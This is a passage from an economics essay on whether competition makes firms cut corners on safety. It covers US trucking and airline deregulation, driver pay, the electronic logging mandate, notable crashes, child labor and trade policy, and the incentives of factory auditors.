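National crash rates can fall even while weak and new carriers remain more dangerous than others. In the hypothetical figures below, new carriers expand, but every carrier becomes 20 percent safer, perhaps because of better brakes and roads.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, established carriers | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Crashes per million miles, new carriers | 1.50 | 1.20 |
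| New carriers' share of all miles | 5% | 20% |
| Crashes per million miles, all carriers | 1.03 | 0.88 |

The overall rate falls by 14 percent, even though new carriers are still 50 percent more dangerous than established ones and their share of the miles driven has quadrupled. If their share had stayed at 5 percent, the overall rate would have fallen further, to 0.82. The roads therefore became safer, but entry made the improvement smaller than it would otherwise have been.

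Traynor and McCarthy's result answers the policy question of whether deregulation as a whole led to more deaths. The evidence on troubled carriers bears more directly on corner-cutting, and financial distress explains it at least as well as Shleifer's income effect does. The records of new carriers are harder to interpret, because an owner may break maintenance rules out of ignorance rather than to save money.

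### Driver pay

Most long-distance drivers are paid by output, usually by the mile. Low pay can therefore encourage them to work longer hours and drive faster, and it can lead experienced drivers to quit. The best-known evidence comes from J.B. Hunt, a large carrier that decided in October 1996 to raise its mileage pay by more than a third. Truck News' *Driver pay linked to safety* reports that the economist Michael Belzer and two colleagues considered pay an extremely strong predictor of safety.

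Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, examined a raise averaging 39.1 percent that one carrier gave its drivers in February 1997. Among drivers who worked there both before and after the raise, crashes became less frequent, even after allowing for their growing experience. Following the same drivers matters because the carrier also closed its training schools and began hiring experienced drivers, which could have reduced crashes without any effect from pay. The study is still limited evidence for the whole industry because it covers a single carrier that changed several policies at once.

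Another study by Belzer and a colleague compared drivers hired under two pay regimes at a large carrier. Higher pay kept experienced drivers in their jobs longer, and experienced drivers had lower crash costs and did more work each month. Competition may not spread higher pay despite these savings, because some of them go to people who would otherwise have been injured, and a carrier earning 2 percent on its sales may be unable to pay a third more in wages while it waits for its own share.

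Evidence from many carriers is less clear about how pay should be raised. Belzer's *Compensation and crash incidence*, a survey-based analysis, found fewer crashes at carriers with better benefits, but higher pay per mile went with more crashes in some cases and fewer in others. Higher pay per mile gives drivers more reason to keep their jobs, but also more reason to keep driving when tired.

BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes research on more than 40,000 carriers. Higher pay was linked to fewer crashes, but the link was weaker when carriers faced greater cost pressure or jobs were scarce. Good pay may not do much to prevent crashes if drivers can't legally meet their delivery schedules.

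### The electronic logging mandate

Federal rules allow truck drivers a working day of up to 14 hours and let them drive for up to 11 of those hours. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20 percent of bus and large-truck crashes involve a tired driver. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. A carrier whose drivers kept accurate logs could lose business to one that promised faster delivery.

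From December 18, 2017, nearly all trucks had to carry an electronic logging device, which records driving time and is harder to manipulate than a paper log. Strict enforcement began on April 1, 2018. The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Large carriers had mostly installed the devices already, so the mandate changed much more for small ones. This let the researchers Scott, Balthrop and Miller compare the two groups. Their MHL News article, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, gives results for January 2017 to September 2018. The changes in crashes and unsafe driving given below are between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018.

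| Carrier size | Intentional hours violations | Weekly crashes | Weekly unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% of inspections | Up 11.6% | Up 43.4% |
| Two to six trucks | Fell substantially | Up by a similar amount | Up 18.6% |
| Large carriers | Already rare, little change | No clear change | Up 6.5% |

After the federal government mandated monitoring devices in trucks, one-truck carriers had 43 percent fewer hours violations but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The researchers believe that small carriers' drivers made up for lost hours by driving faster and more aggressively. Their full study used four million inspections, with eight large carriers as a control group. The evidence that crashes increased is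 weaker. After accounting for freight volumes, new registrations and the number of inspections, the researchers were more confident that small carriers' crashes had not fallen than that they had risen.

The findings on speeding also met an objection in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, which quotes an industry source who saw speeding violations fall, perhaps because many logging systems also report a truck's speed to managers. Both accounts may be right for different carriers, since a manager at a large company can act on a driver's speed report, while an owner-operator usually receives reports about their own driving.

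The government's mandate made cheating harder for every carrier at once, so compliance rose substantially within months. Adams would have hoped for this result, which runs against Shleifer's doubts about regulation. But the mandate did not change drivers' pay or customers' deadlines. It made one way of saving time harder, and some drivers apparently turned to another that the devices did not record.

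Drivers and carriers also found ways to defeat the electronic logging devices. According to Gallagher's *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*, the National Transportation Safety Board warned in 2024, after a truck crash, that companies were creating false logs. In December 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking safety, tightened its checks on new devices. Reports of blatant tampering and fraud led to the change, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze*.

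The regulator has since revoked approval for more devices, but Heavy Duty Trucking reports that revoking one device removes only a small percentage of those with the same fault. Some revoked devices return to the approved list under different names. In May 2026, inspectors across North America focused their annual three-day campaign on false and altered logs.

### Carriers that reopen under new names

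Trucking companies can change names too. After a bad safety record or a penalty, the owner of what the industry calls a chameleon carrier closes the company and reopens it with a new name and federal registration number, often using the same trucks. This gives owners less reason to protect a company's reputation. Like the failing firm in McManus and Schaur's model, a chameleon carrier can escape some of the later costs of an injury, but its owner stays in business.

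In 2000, the computer system that selected carriers for inspection needed 30 months of data before it could flag one, so an owner who changed the company's identity every two years could have indefinitely avoided being flagged. These identity changes also complicate research on new entrants, because a carrier with a recent registration may be an old offender under a new name rather than a beginner.

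Congress considered legislation against chameleon carriers in 2026. Guthrie (2026), in *Trucking industry reacts to legislation aimed at chameleon carriers*, covered the industry's response to the SAFE Act in July. A separate measure, the REVOKE Act, would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain carriers' registration numbers (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). The two measures take different approaches to detecting repeat offenders (Garner-Bunch, *Catching chameleons*, 2026). In November, the FMCSA added registration fraud to the categories in its public complaint system (FleetOwner, *FMCSA enhances complaint center to improve safety reporting*, 2026).

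The wider enforcement campaign has focused on drivers' qualifications. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) said in May that inspectors had taken more than 20,000 truckers off the road since June 2025 for failing to meet basic requirements, and that states had revoked more than 28,000 licenses that the department considered illegally issued. These actions may remove dangerous drivers, but they do not directly stop carriers from giving qualified drivers impossible schedules or trucks with bad brakes.

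Large-truck crashes killed 5,340 people in 2024, 58 percent more than in 2009. They killed an estimated 4,982 people in 2025, 7 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). Total traffic deaths fell by about the same percentage, so large-truck crashes accounted for 13.6 percent of the total in both years.

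The rate of fatal truck crashes was also falling before the enforcement campaign started. NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) reports 1.77 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles in 2022 and 1.58 in 2024. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence that the campaign made trucking safer.

Freight brokers, who match customers' loads with carriers, have also started to respond by moving business to established carriers that they have checked, according to Wolfe (2026) in *The for-hire market is rewriting broker-carrier relations*. This makes a long, clean record more valuable and gives carriers with bad records less to gain from a new identity. It also makes it harder for honest new carriers to find work, though one aim of the 1980 Act was to make that easier.

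## American airlines after deregulation in 1978

For forty years, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between American states, which routes they could serve and what fares they could charge. Because airlines could not undercut each other, they competed on service. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls. Airlines could choose their routes by the end of 1981 and set their fares a year later, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

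Congress did not deregulate safety. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) points out that only the economic regulator closed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified airlines and aircraft, approved each airline's maintenance program, and set training rules and working hours for crews. But McKenzie also described how price competition could make flying more dangerous under unchanged rules. Any airline that had exceeded the FAA's minimum standards while the government protected its fares could legally lower its standards to that minimum.

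Airline deregulation was an experiment similar to trucking deregulation, which began two years later, but it left better records. Large airlines had to report their accounts and accidents to the government, so researchers could check whether an airline had more accidents after a bad financial year.

### The accident record

Flying became safer after deregulation. *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities* (Bylow and Savage, 1991) counted 387 accidents from 1968 to 1978 and 237 from 1979 to 1989. Because the number of flights had grown, the accident rate fell even more, from 6.5 to 3.5 per million departures. The figures below come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*.

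| Year | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Accidents per 100 million miles | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 90 | 17 | 7.97 | 1.50 |
| 1970 | 55 | 8 | 2.05 | 0.30 |
| 1975 | 37 | 3 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| 1980 | 19 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 1990 | 24 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2000 | 56 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 2010 | 28 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Since March 1997 the figures have included many small commuter planes, which makes earlier and later years hard to compare. The rate for all accidents had already risen in 1995 and 1996. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, counts a single serious injury on board as an accident in its *Statistical Reviews*, even if the plane didn't crash.

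Fatal accidents have become much rarer. AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) puts the fatal accident rate at 0.030 per 100,000 flight hours for 1983 to 2000 and 0.006 for the years after 2001. Nobody died on a scheduled U.S. airline flight in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. In January 2025 a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the plane and three on the helicopter.

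Because airline safety had been improving for decades before 1978, the question is whether deregulation slowed the improvement. In *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, the MIT economist Nancy Rose (1987) fitted a trend to accidents from 1955 to 1986. She found that the accident rate per departure fell by about 6.4 percent a year and did not rise above the trend after deregulation. In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) added data for 1987 to 1990 and found accident rates slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to tell a real change from chance.

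The causes of accidents also give little support to the idea that airlines skimped on maintenance. Oster and Zorn, whose work Rose summarizes, found that between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents per departure fell by 54 percent overall and by 71 percent for accidents that began with equipment failure. But Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, cite reports that pilots had become less experienced and a union survey in which pilots described more deferred repairs. Newer jets needed less maintenance, so airlines could spend less on safety and still have fewer accidents, though they might have had even fewer if they had kept up their spending.

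As in trucking, the main worry was new carriers. Barnett and Higgins estimated that from 1979 to 1986 a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on new ones. However, only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had just one. Studies of all accidents, which are more common than fatal ones, generally found new airlines no worse than old ones, and an analysis by William Evans put the new airlines' accident rate at about half that of established carriers.

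Deregulation also saved lives on the roads, because lower fares led some people to fly instead of drive. Bylow and Savage estimated that this prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year. This is a benefit of the 1978 Act, but it doesn't show whether airlines cut corners on safety.

### Rose's study of 35 airlines

As in trucking, falling accident rates could hide a worsening record at the poorest firms. To look for this, Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The average airline in the sample had 1.35 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. With events this rare, one unlucky year can make a careful airline look reckless, so Rose used the Poisson model, a standard method for counts of rare events:

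expected accidents = *D* × exp(*a* + *bM* + other factors)

Here *D* is the number of departures and *M* is the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The coefficient *b* measures how strongly accidents depend on that margin. The model uses the previous year's margin because accidents cost money, so a low margin in the same year could be a result of an accident rather than a cause. The other factors include average flight length, the airline's past flying experience, its share of international flights and whether it flew in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. The model also accounts for changes that affected every airline in a given year, such as better radar.

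Rose estimated *b* at −0.97, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher goes with 7.4 percent fewer accidents in the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. An airline with 100,000 departures a year would have one fewer accident every 40 years. That effect is too small to see in one airline's record, which may be why earlier studies of fewer airlines over shorter periods found no effect.

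The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This second result is more persuasive because good managers might produce both high profits and safe flights, in which case a comparison between airlines would show a link even if profits had no effect on safety.

The link between lower margins and more accidents seemed to come mostly from smaller airlines. Among airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, a margin 7.6 points lower was associated with about a fifth more accidents. The six largest airlines showed no clear effect. But accidents were too rare to rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that end without death, serious injury or major damage. Among 26 airlines from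 1981 to 1986, each extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest airlines, higher margins were associated with more reported incidents.

Airlines reported many of these incidents themselves, so the figures partly depend on how willing they were to report them. If struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, the true link at smaller airlines would be stronger than the measured one.

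Rose suggested several reasons why the effect differed between large and small airlines. Large airlines have more cash and can borrow more easily in a bad year. The FAA may also supervise them more closely, and their many flights provide more evidence of how safe they are. Small airlines therefore have more need to put off spending and more freedom to do so. Even the small airlines in this study were large for the industry, because Rose lacked the financial data to include commuter carriers.

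None of this evidence measures competition. Rose wrote that the result was not an argument for or against deregulation, because judging deregulation would also require knowing how it changed profits and whether airlines had previously provided too much or too little safety. Like the evidence on troubled trucking companies, the result could be explained equally well by financial distress or by Shleifer's income effect. When an airline is close to bankruptcy, its shareholders may prefer to gamble on spending less on safety, since they keep the savings if nothing goes wrong and lose only their remaining stake if something does.

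Rose's two findings are compatible. If deregulation had permanently cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, her estimate implies about 5 percent more accidents. Ordinary safety improvements reduced the accident rate by that much every nine months. The steady industry trend therefore rules out a large deterioration, but a 5 percent increase in accidents could easily go unnoticed in it.

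### Later tests

Several researchers have confirmed the link between airlines' finances and accidents. Evans found almost the same effect of profit margins in 105 airlines, and Noronha and Singal reached a similar conclusion in 2004 using bond ratings, which estimate how likely a company is to repay its debts. Dionne and coauthors argued in 1997 that managers have some freedom to choose how safe to be, because accidents are unlikely and airlines, like trucking companies, bear only part of the cost when one happens.

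Golbe's 1986 study of 11 large airlines in the 1960s, however, found no significant link between profits and accidents. Madsen found in 2013 that airlines close to their profit targets had more accidents than those far above or far below them. This pattern is more consistent with managers trying to reach the year's target than with owners running out of money, which suggests that fairly healthy airlines may also cut corners.

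Mark Kennet studied maintenance directly, using the complete histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, airlines waited longer between visits to the repair shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down in flight. Rose thought this might reflect more efficient maintenance. This evidence suggests that spending less on maintenance is not always corner-cutting, though data on 42 engines can't show whether the same is true for other parts of an aircraft.

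Fuel prices offer another test of whether cost pressure affects safety, because airlines do not control them. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) compared fuel prices with monthly accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10 percent rise in the price of jet fuel was associated with 8 to 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents three months later, or about one more every two months. The association appeared only at that three-month delay, which weakens the result.

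Stamolampros also asked whether managers' decisions or employees' stress explained the pattern. Airlines broke more workplace safety rules per inspection after fuel prices rose, and months with more violations had more accidents. Online reviews by airline employees did not predict accidents. He concluded that managers' decisions were more likely the cause, but he had 286 months of data on violations and only 80 on reviews, so the comparison favored that explanation. Violations of workplace rules are also a rough measure of how an airline maintains its planes.

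Higher fuel prices reduce airlines' profits without adding competitors. To measure competition, Stamolampros calculated how much a few airlines dominated the market each month. Accidents were fewer when the market was more concentrated, as expected if competition makes flying less safe, but the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual level.

### ValuJet flight 592

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, started in 1993 with two aging DC-9 jets and had about 50 planes less than three years later. It kept its costs down partly by hiring other companies to do its heavy maintenance. On May 11, 1996, its Flight 592 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

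The fire started among chemical oxygen generators in the cargo hold. These canisters supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when triggered. Mechanics at SabreTech, a ValuJet contractor, had removed them from other planes. Their instructions required a plastic safety cap on each unused generator, but SabreTech had no caps, and mechanics signed off on the work anyway. A shipping ticket described the canisters as empty. ValuJet's staff accepted them as cargo, although the airline was not permitted to carry hazardous materials.

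In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed SabreTech for failing to pack and label the generators properly, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. The FAA had rejected an earlier recommendation for such equipment, partly because of its cost. The NTSB also found that the FAA had not monitored ValuJet's maintenance closely enough.

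Those findings establish that supervision failed. They don't establish that competition caused the failure, though that is a reasonable inference. Contracting out saved money, and SabreTech had to pay ValuJet for each day it returned a plane late, so its mechanics had a reason to hurry. But ValuJet had earned more than $60 million in 1995, so neither the income effect nor financial distress explains much in its case. Selection fits better, because low costs let ValuJet expand quickly, and neither its own supervision nor the FAA's kept pace.

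### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Alaska Airlines had flown for decades before deregulation. On January 31, 2000, one of its MD-83 jets crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that keeps the nose level. A long screw turning inside a nut moves the stabilizer, and the nut's threads had worn away.

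The NTSB's 2002 report attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. In 1985 Alaska greased the mechanism every 700 flight hours. By 1996, after several extensions, it did so every eight months, or about every 2,550 flight hours. The interval between checks for wear grew from 5,000 hours to about 9,550. The FAA had accepted these changes. The investigators concluded that the longer lubrication interval made a missed or careless greasing more dangerous, and that the longer inspection interval let the wear continue undetected. They also faulted the plane's design, which had no backup if the threads failed.

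The accident report on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 does not show that the airline chose its greasing intervals because of a rival's fares. Low-fare competition put Alaska under pressure in the early 1990s, when it lost money, and fewer maintenance visits meant lower labor costs and more time in the air. But Alaska first extended the intervals before then, and by 1996 the manufacturer's guidance allowed up to 3,600 hours between greasings. The airline was profitable again in the years before the crash.

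The case also shows a limit to Kennet's reassuring result. An airline that services its engines too rarely will have more engine shutdowns, usually without a crash, and can then correct its mistake. It gets no such warning of a worn stabilizer nut unless a mechanic measures the wear, and Alaska had also lengthened the interval between those measurements.

### Penalties after crashes

Passengers could discourage corner-cutting by avoiding airlines that crash. Rose describes a study in which Borenstein and Zimmerman tested this using U.S. airline crashes from 1962 to 1985. Across 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day after the accident, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

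Before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on demand. After 13 accidents from 1978 to 1985, airlines lost traffic equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's volume over four months, mostly in the first two. That implies more than $100 million in lost revenue per crash, far more than the fall in share value, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be close to zero.

Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's shares fell by about 2.3 percent over two days after crashes caused by pilot error, and by roughly half as much after crashes that were not the airline's fault. A larger fall when the airline was to blame would be better evidence that the market punishes carelessness, but this difference could be due to chance. Higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of the loss after pilot-error crashes.

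Even if the larger estimates are right, an airline has little financial reason to spend more on safety. Suppose that putting off some maintenance raises the yearly risk of a fatal crash by 1 in 1,000. The expected cost is then $12,000 a year for a $12 million loss in share value, or $100,000 for a $100 million loss in revenue. Putting off a few overhauls could save more than either. If a crash would kill 100 people, the same decision would kill an average of one person every ten years.

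Passengers may care about safety even if an airline loses little after a crash. They may reasonably treat one crash as bad luck, and an airline they already distrusted might lose much more. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided doing so during the first two weeks, but bookings nearly recovered within two months.

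Regulators have imposed some of the heaviest penalties. When an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell about 10 percent in four days, then another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. ValuJet stopped flying for more than three months in 1996 under an agreement with the FAA. The following year it merged with a smaller airline and took that company's name, AirTran.

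Stricter FAA rules could also prevent accidents. In 1978, the year Congress deregulated fares, the FAA tightened pilot qualification, training and maintenance requirements for commuter airlines. According to Rose's survey, these airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mainly because fewer accidents resulted from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather.

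## Child labor and factory safety in outsourced manufacturing

A clothing brand rarely owns the factories that sew its clothes. It designs a shirt, asks several factories for prices, and places the order with one that accepts its price and delivery date. Shoppers will pay extra for the brand they want, so the brand can earn profits above the competitive level. Thousands of factories offer sewing, so competition leaves each of them little beyond its costs. Outsourcing can therefore leave the factory responsible for safe conditions while the brand has the money to pay for them.

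Suppose a factory spends $4.85 making a shirt and sells it for $5.00 to a brand, which retails it for $25. If the brand demands 10 cents off, the factory loses two-thirds of its profit, while the brand saves 0.4 percent of the retail price. If safe wiring and fire doors would add 10 cents to the cost of each shirt, the factory can now install them only at a loss. The brand could easily pay for them, but shoppers won't reward it for doing so because they can't see the safety improvements.

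Tight delivery dates create similar pressure. A factory with 20 days to finish 30 days of sewing can make its staff work overtime or pass part of the order to a subcontractor. The factory keeps part of the price, so the subcontractor works for even less, and the brand's inspectors may not know the subcontractor exists.

### Buyers' prices and deadlines

Mark Anner, a labor researcher at Penn State, attributed low pay, forced overtime and unsafe buildings in Bangladesh to falling prices and short lead times in *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains* (Anner, 2019). He combined a twelve-month survey of factory owners with data on raw material prices. According to Apparel Insider, a trade publication, he found that the prices brands paid to Bangladeshi factories had fallen by 13 percent since the 2013 Rana Plaza building collapse, and that neither cotton prices nor exchange rates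 explained the fall. Suppliers' profit margins fell by 13.3 percent between 2011 and 2016.

Indian suppliers faced similar demands in 2017 and 2018. *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global Supply Chains and the Employment Relations Squeeze*, Harvard Business School's summary of another study by Anner, reports that the suppliers responded by raising hourly production quotas, using more overtime and sending more work to unregistered factories. *Leveraging Desperation* (Anner, 2020) reports that many buyers canceled orders retroactively when the pandemic closed shops in 2020. Many reinstated the orders after suppliers and labor groups protested.

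This evidence makes it plausible that the prices brands pay affect factory conditions, but it does not measure how much of the harm buyers cause. Factory owners have a reason to blame their customers. Also, if a factory's profit margin were 10 percent of sales, a 13.3 percent fall would reduce it to about 8.7 percent, which would still leave the owner some money to spend on safety.

### How many children work, and where

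Nearly 138 million children were in child labor in 2024, about 54 million of them in hazardous work, according to UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025). UNICEF produces these estimates with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency. The total was 246 million in 2000. It rose between 2016 and 2020 and has since fallen by more than 20 million, but governments missed their target of ending child labor by 2025. The ILO still used the 138 million figure in June 2026, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *World must accelerate efforts to end child labour* (2026).

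Sub-Saharan Africa has about 87 million child laborers, almost two-thirds of the world total. These estimates come from national surveys that represent 60 percent of the world's children, according to the International Cocoa Initiative, and families may not admit that their children work.

Agriculture accounts for 61 percent of child labor, services for 27 percent and industry for 13 percent. Industry, which includes mining, employs about 18 million children, many of whom make goods for local buyers. Competition among export factories can therefore directly explain only a small part of the world's child labor, even if it explains much of it in particular trades.

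### Competition and poverty in Vietnam and India

Shleifer argued that a firm has to hire children once its rivals do. This is hard to test because poor places tend to have both intense competition and many working children. Two studies of trade policy come closer to separating the effects of competition from those of poverty.

Vietnam opened its rice market to international trade in the 1990s. A higher rice price makes a child's work in the fields more valuable, which could increase child labor, but it also makes rice-growing families richer, which could reduce it. *The effect of trade liberalization on child labor* (Edmonds and Pavcnik, 2005) compared households across regions and years as rice prices changed. Child labor fell where prices rose, and it fell most in households that sold far more rice than they bought. Families evidently used the extra income to keep their children out of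 work. In the American metal mines described earlier, by contrast, the incentive to produce more outweighed the effect of having more cash.

India's tariff cuts in the 1990s provide a test of the effects of cheaper foreign competition. In return for a 1991 loan from the International Monetary Fund, the government cut the average tariff from 83 percent to 30 percent by 1997. Few people had foreseen the cuts, and some districts were much more exposed to them because of the industries they already had. *Trade Adjustment and Human Capital Investments* (Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova, 2007) used surveys from 1987–88 and 1999–2000 covering more than 95,000 rural children aged 10 to 14.

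School attendance was rising quickly across rural India. A child's chance of attending rose by 17 percentage points in a district that lost no tariff protection and by 15 points in one with an average loss, but fell by 4.5 points in the district with the largest loss. Child labor also declined less in districts that lost more protection. The researchers found no such pattern before the reform, which makes it less likely that these districts were already falling behind.

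In Nilgiri, a district in southern India, 47 percent of rural workers grew tea. The tariff on imported tea fell from 80 to 24 percent, and both poverty and school attendance worsened during the 1990s, according to a study summarized by CEPR, a network of economists.

These results support Shleifer's claim that competition lowers incomes, but they give much less support to his next step, that firms hire children to match their rivals. Most of the extra work was unpaid housework, largely by girls, and more children were neither working nor in school. Edmonds and colleagues found little sign that employers wanted more child workers. Their preferred explanation is that families who had become poorer relative to those in other districts kept children out of school to save on fees, books and uniforms. By one estimate, schooling a single child cost the poorest tenth of Indians 7 percent of their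 annual income.

The income effect therefore seems to have worked through parents' decisions about what they could afford for their children, rather than through factory owners. But the surveys missed bonded, trafficked and homeless children, and they may reveal little about trades such as bangle-making, where employers did hire children for wages. Because the study compared districts, it can't show whether free trade raised or lowered child labor in India as a whole.

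### Whether bans help the children

If children work because their families are poor, a ban may hurt them. A family that needs another 60 rupees a week to feed itself might send two children to work for 30 rupees each. If a badly enforced ban makes employers worry about fines and bribes, and they cut children's pay to 20 rupees in response, the family has to send a third child to work.

India's 1986 child labor ban seems to have pushed some children into work. It prohibited hiring children under 14 in listed industries but exempted family businesses and most farms. Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, compared children aged 10 to 13 who had a sibling under 14 with children of the same age whose sibling was older. Both groups were too young to work legally in the listed industries, but only the first had a sibling whose wages the ban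 was likely to reduce. After the ban, children in the first group became 0.9 percentage points more likely to work than the others, an increase of 7.8 percent over the earlier rate. Children's wages fell relative to adults', and affected families owned slightly fewer assets.

The increase was relative, because child work was declining in India throughout the period. Enforcement was also weak. From 2002 to 2008, inspectors found about 163,000 violations in more than 3 million inspections, and courts convicted about 8,700 employers. A newspaper reported in 1994 that a false age certificate cost 100 rupees.

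Brazil raised the minimum working age from 14 to 16 in December 1998. *The Short- And Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (Piza, Souza and colleagues, 2022) compares children born just before and just after the ban's cutoff date. The ban had no measurable effect on children as a whole, but among urban 14-year-old boys, paid work fell by 35 percent and the number who attended school without working rose by about 10 percent. The researchers found no lasting effect on education or wages. Bargain and Boutin also found no sizable overall effect, but they found that child labor fell by 4 percentage points in states with more labor inspections.

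In 2014, Bolivia instead legalized some work from the age of 10 and gave working children the same protections as adults. *Reducing child labour* (Lakdawala, Martínez and Vera-Cossio, 2025) found that work by children under 14 fell by about 22 percent. The number of child labor inspections had more than doubled, and the decline was largest near labor ministry offices and in visible workplaces. To avoid attention, employers apparently stopped hiring young children. Conditions did not improve for those who kept working, and the decline faded after Bolivia reversed the law in 2018.

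In these cases, inspection seems to matter more than whether the law permits the work. A ban can help Adams's nine reluctant manufacturers only where inspectors also visit the tenth manufacturer's mill. Even a well-enforced ban leaves families short of money. Bharadwaj and colleagues recommend cash payments to families and more spending on education.

### Two disasters and their inspections

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire as part of an extortion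 attempt, but the arson does not explain why workers could not get out of a newly certified factory.

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before. A bank and the shops on the lower floors stayed closed the next morning, but managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back. Auditors had previously checked at least two of the five factories against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a program set up by European retailers, but they had not tested whether the building was structurally sound.

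Price pressure may have contributed to the factory managers' decision to keep working in Rana Plaza when the bank in the same building closed. Everyone had seen the same cracks, but a bank can close for a day at little cost, while a factory that ships late may have to pay for air freight or accept a lower price. Still, many factories with the same deadlines did not operate in cracked buildings, and the building's owner had added floors illegally. Greed and poor enforcement of building rules are also plausible contributing causes.

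### Who chooses and pays the inspector

A factory that fails an audit can lose its customers, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. If the factory also chooses and pays the auditor, honest auditors may lose business to lenient ones. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to remove this incentive for leniency in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The law there required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions.

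These auditors competed intensely on price. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors evidently did not take them.

The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

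- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Plants also reduced their actual pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports exposed those plants to the greatest penalties.

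Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The change in behavior therefore came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The result also depended on a regulator that punished violations. A truthful report on a clothing factory will do less good if the brand ignores it and keeps ordering at the same price.

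### Campaigns against brands

In the 1990s, protesters tried to make use of brands' profits above what a competitive market would allow by accusing Nike, Adidas and Reebok of buying from sweatshops in Indonesia. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied the results in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010) by comparing wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and districts with wage growth at other plants, before and after the campaigns began.

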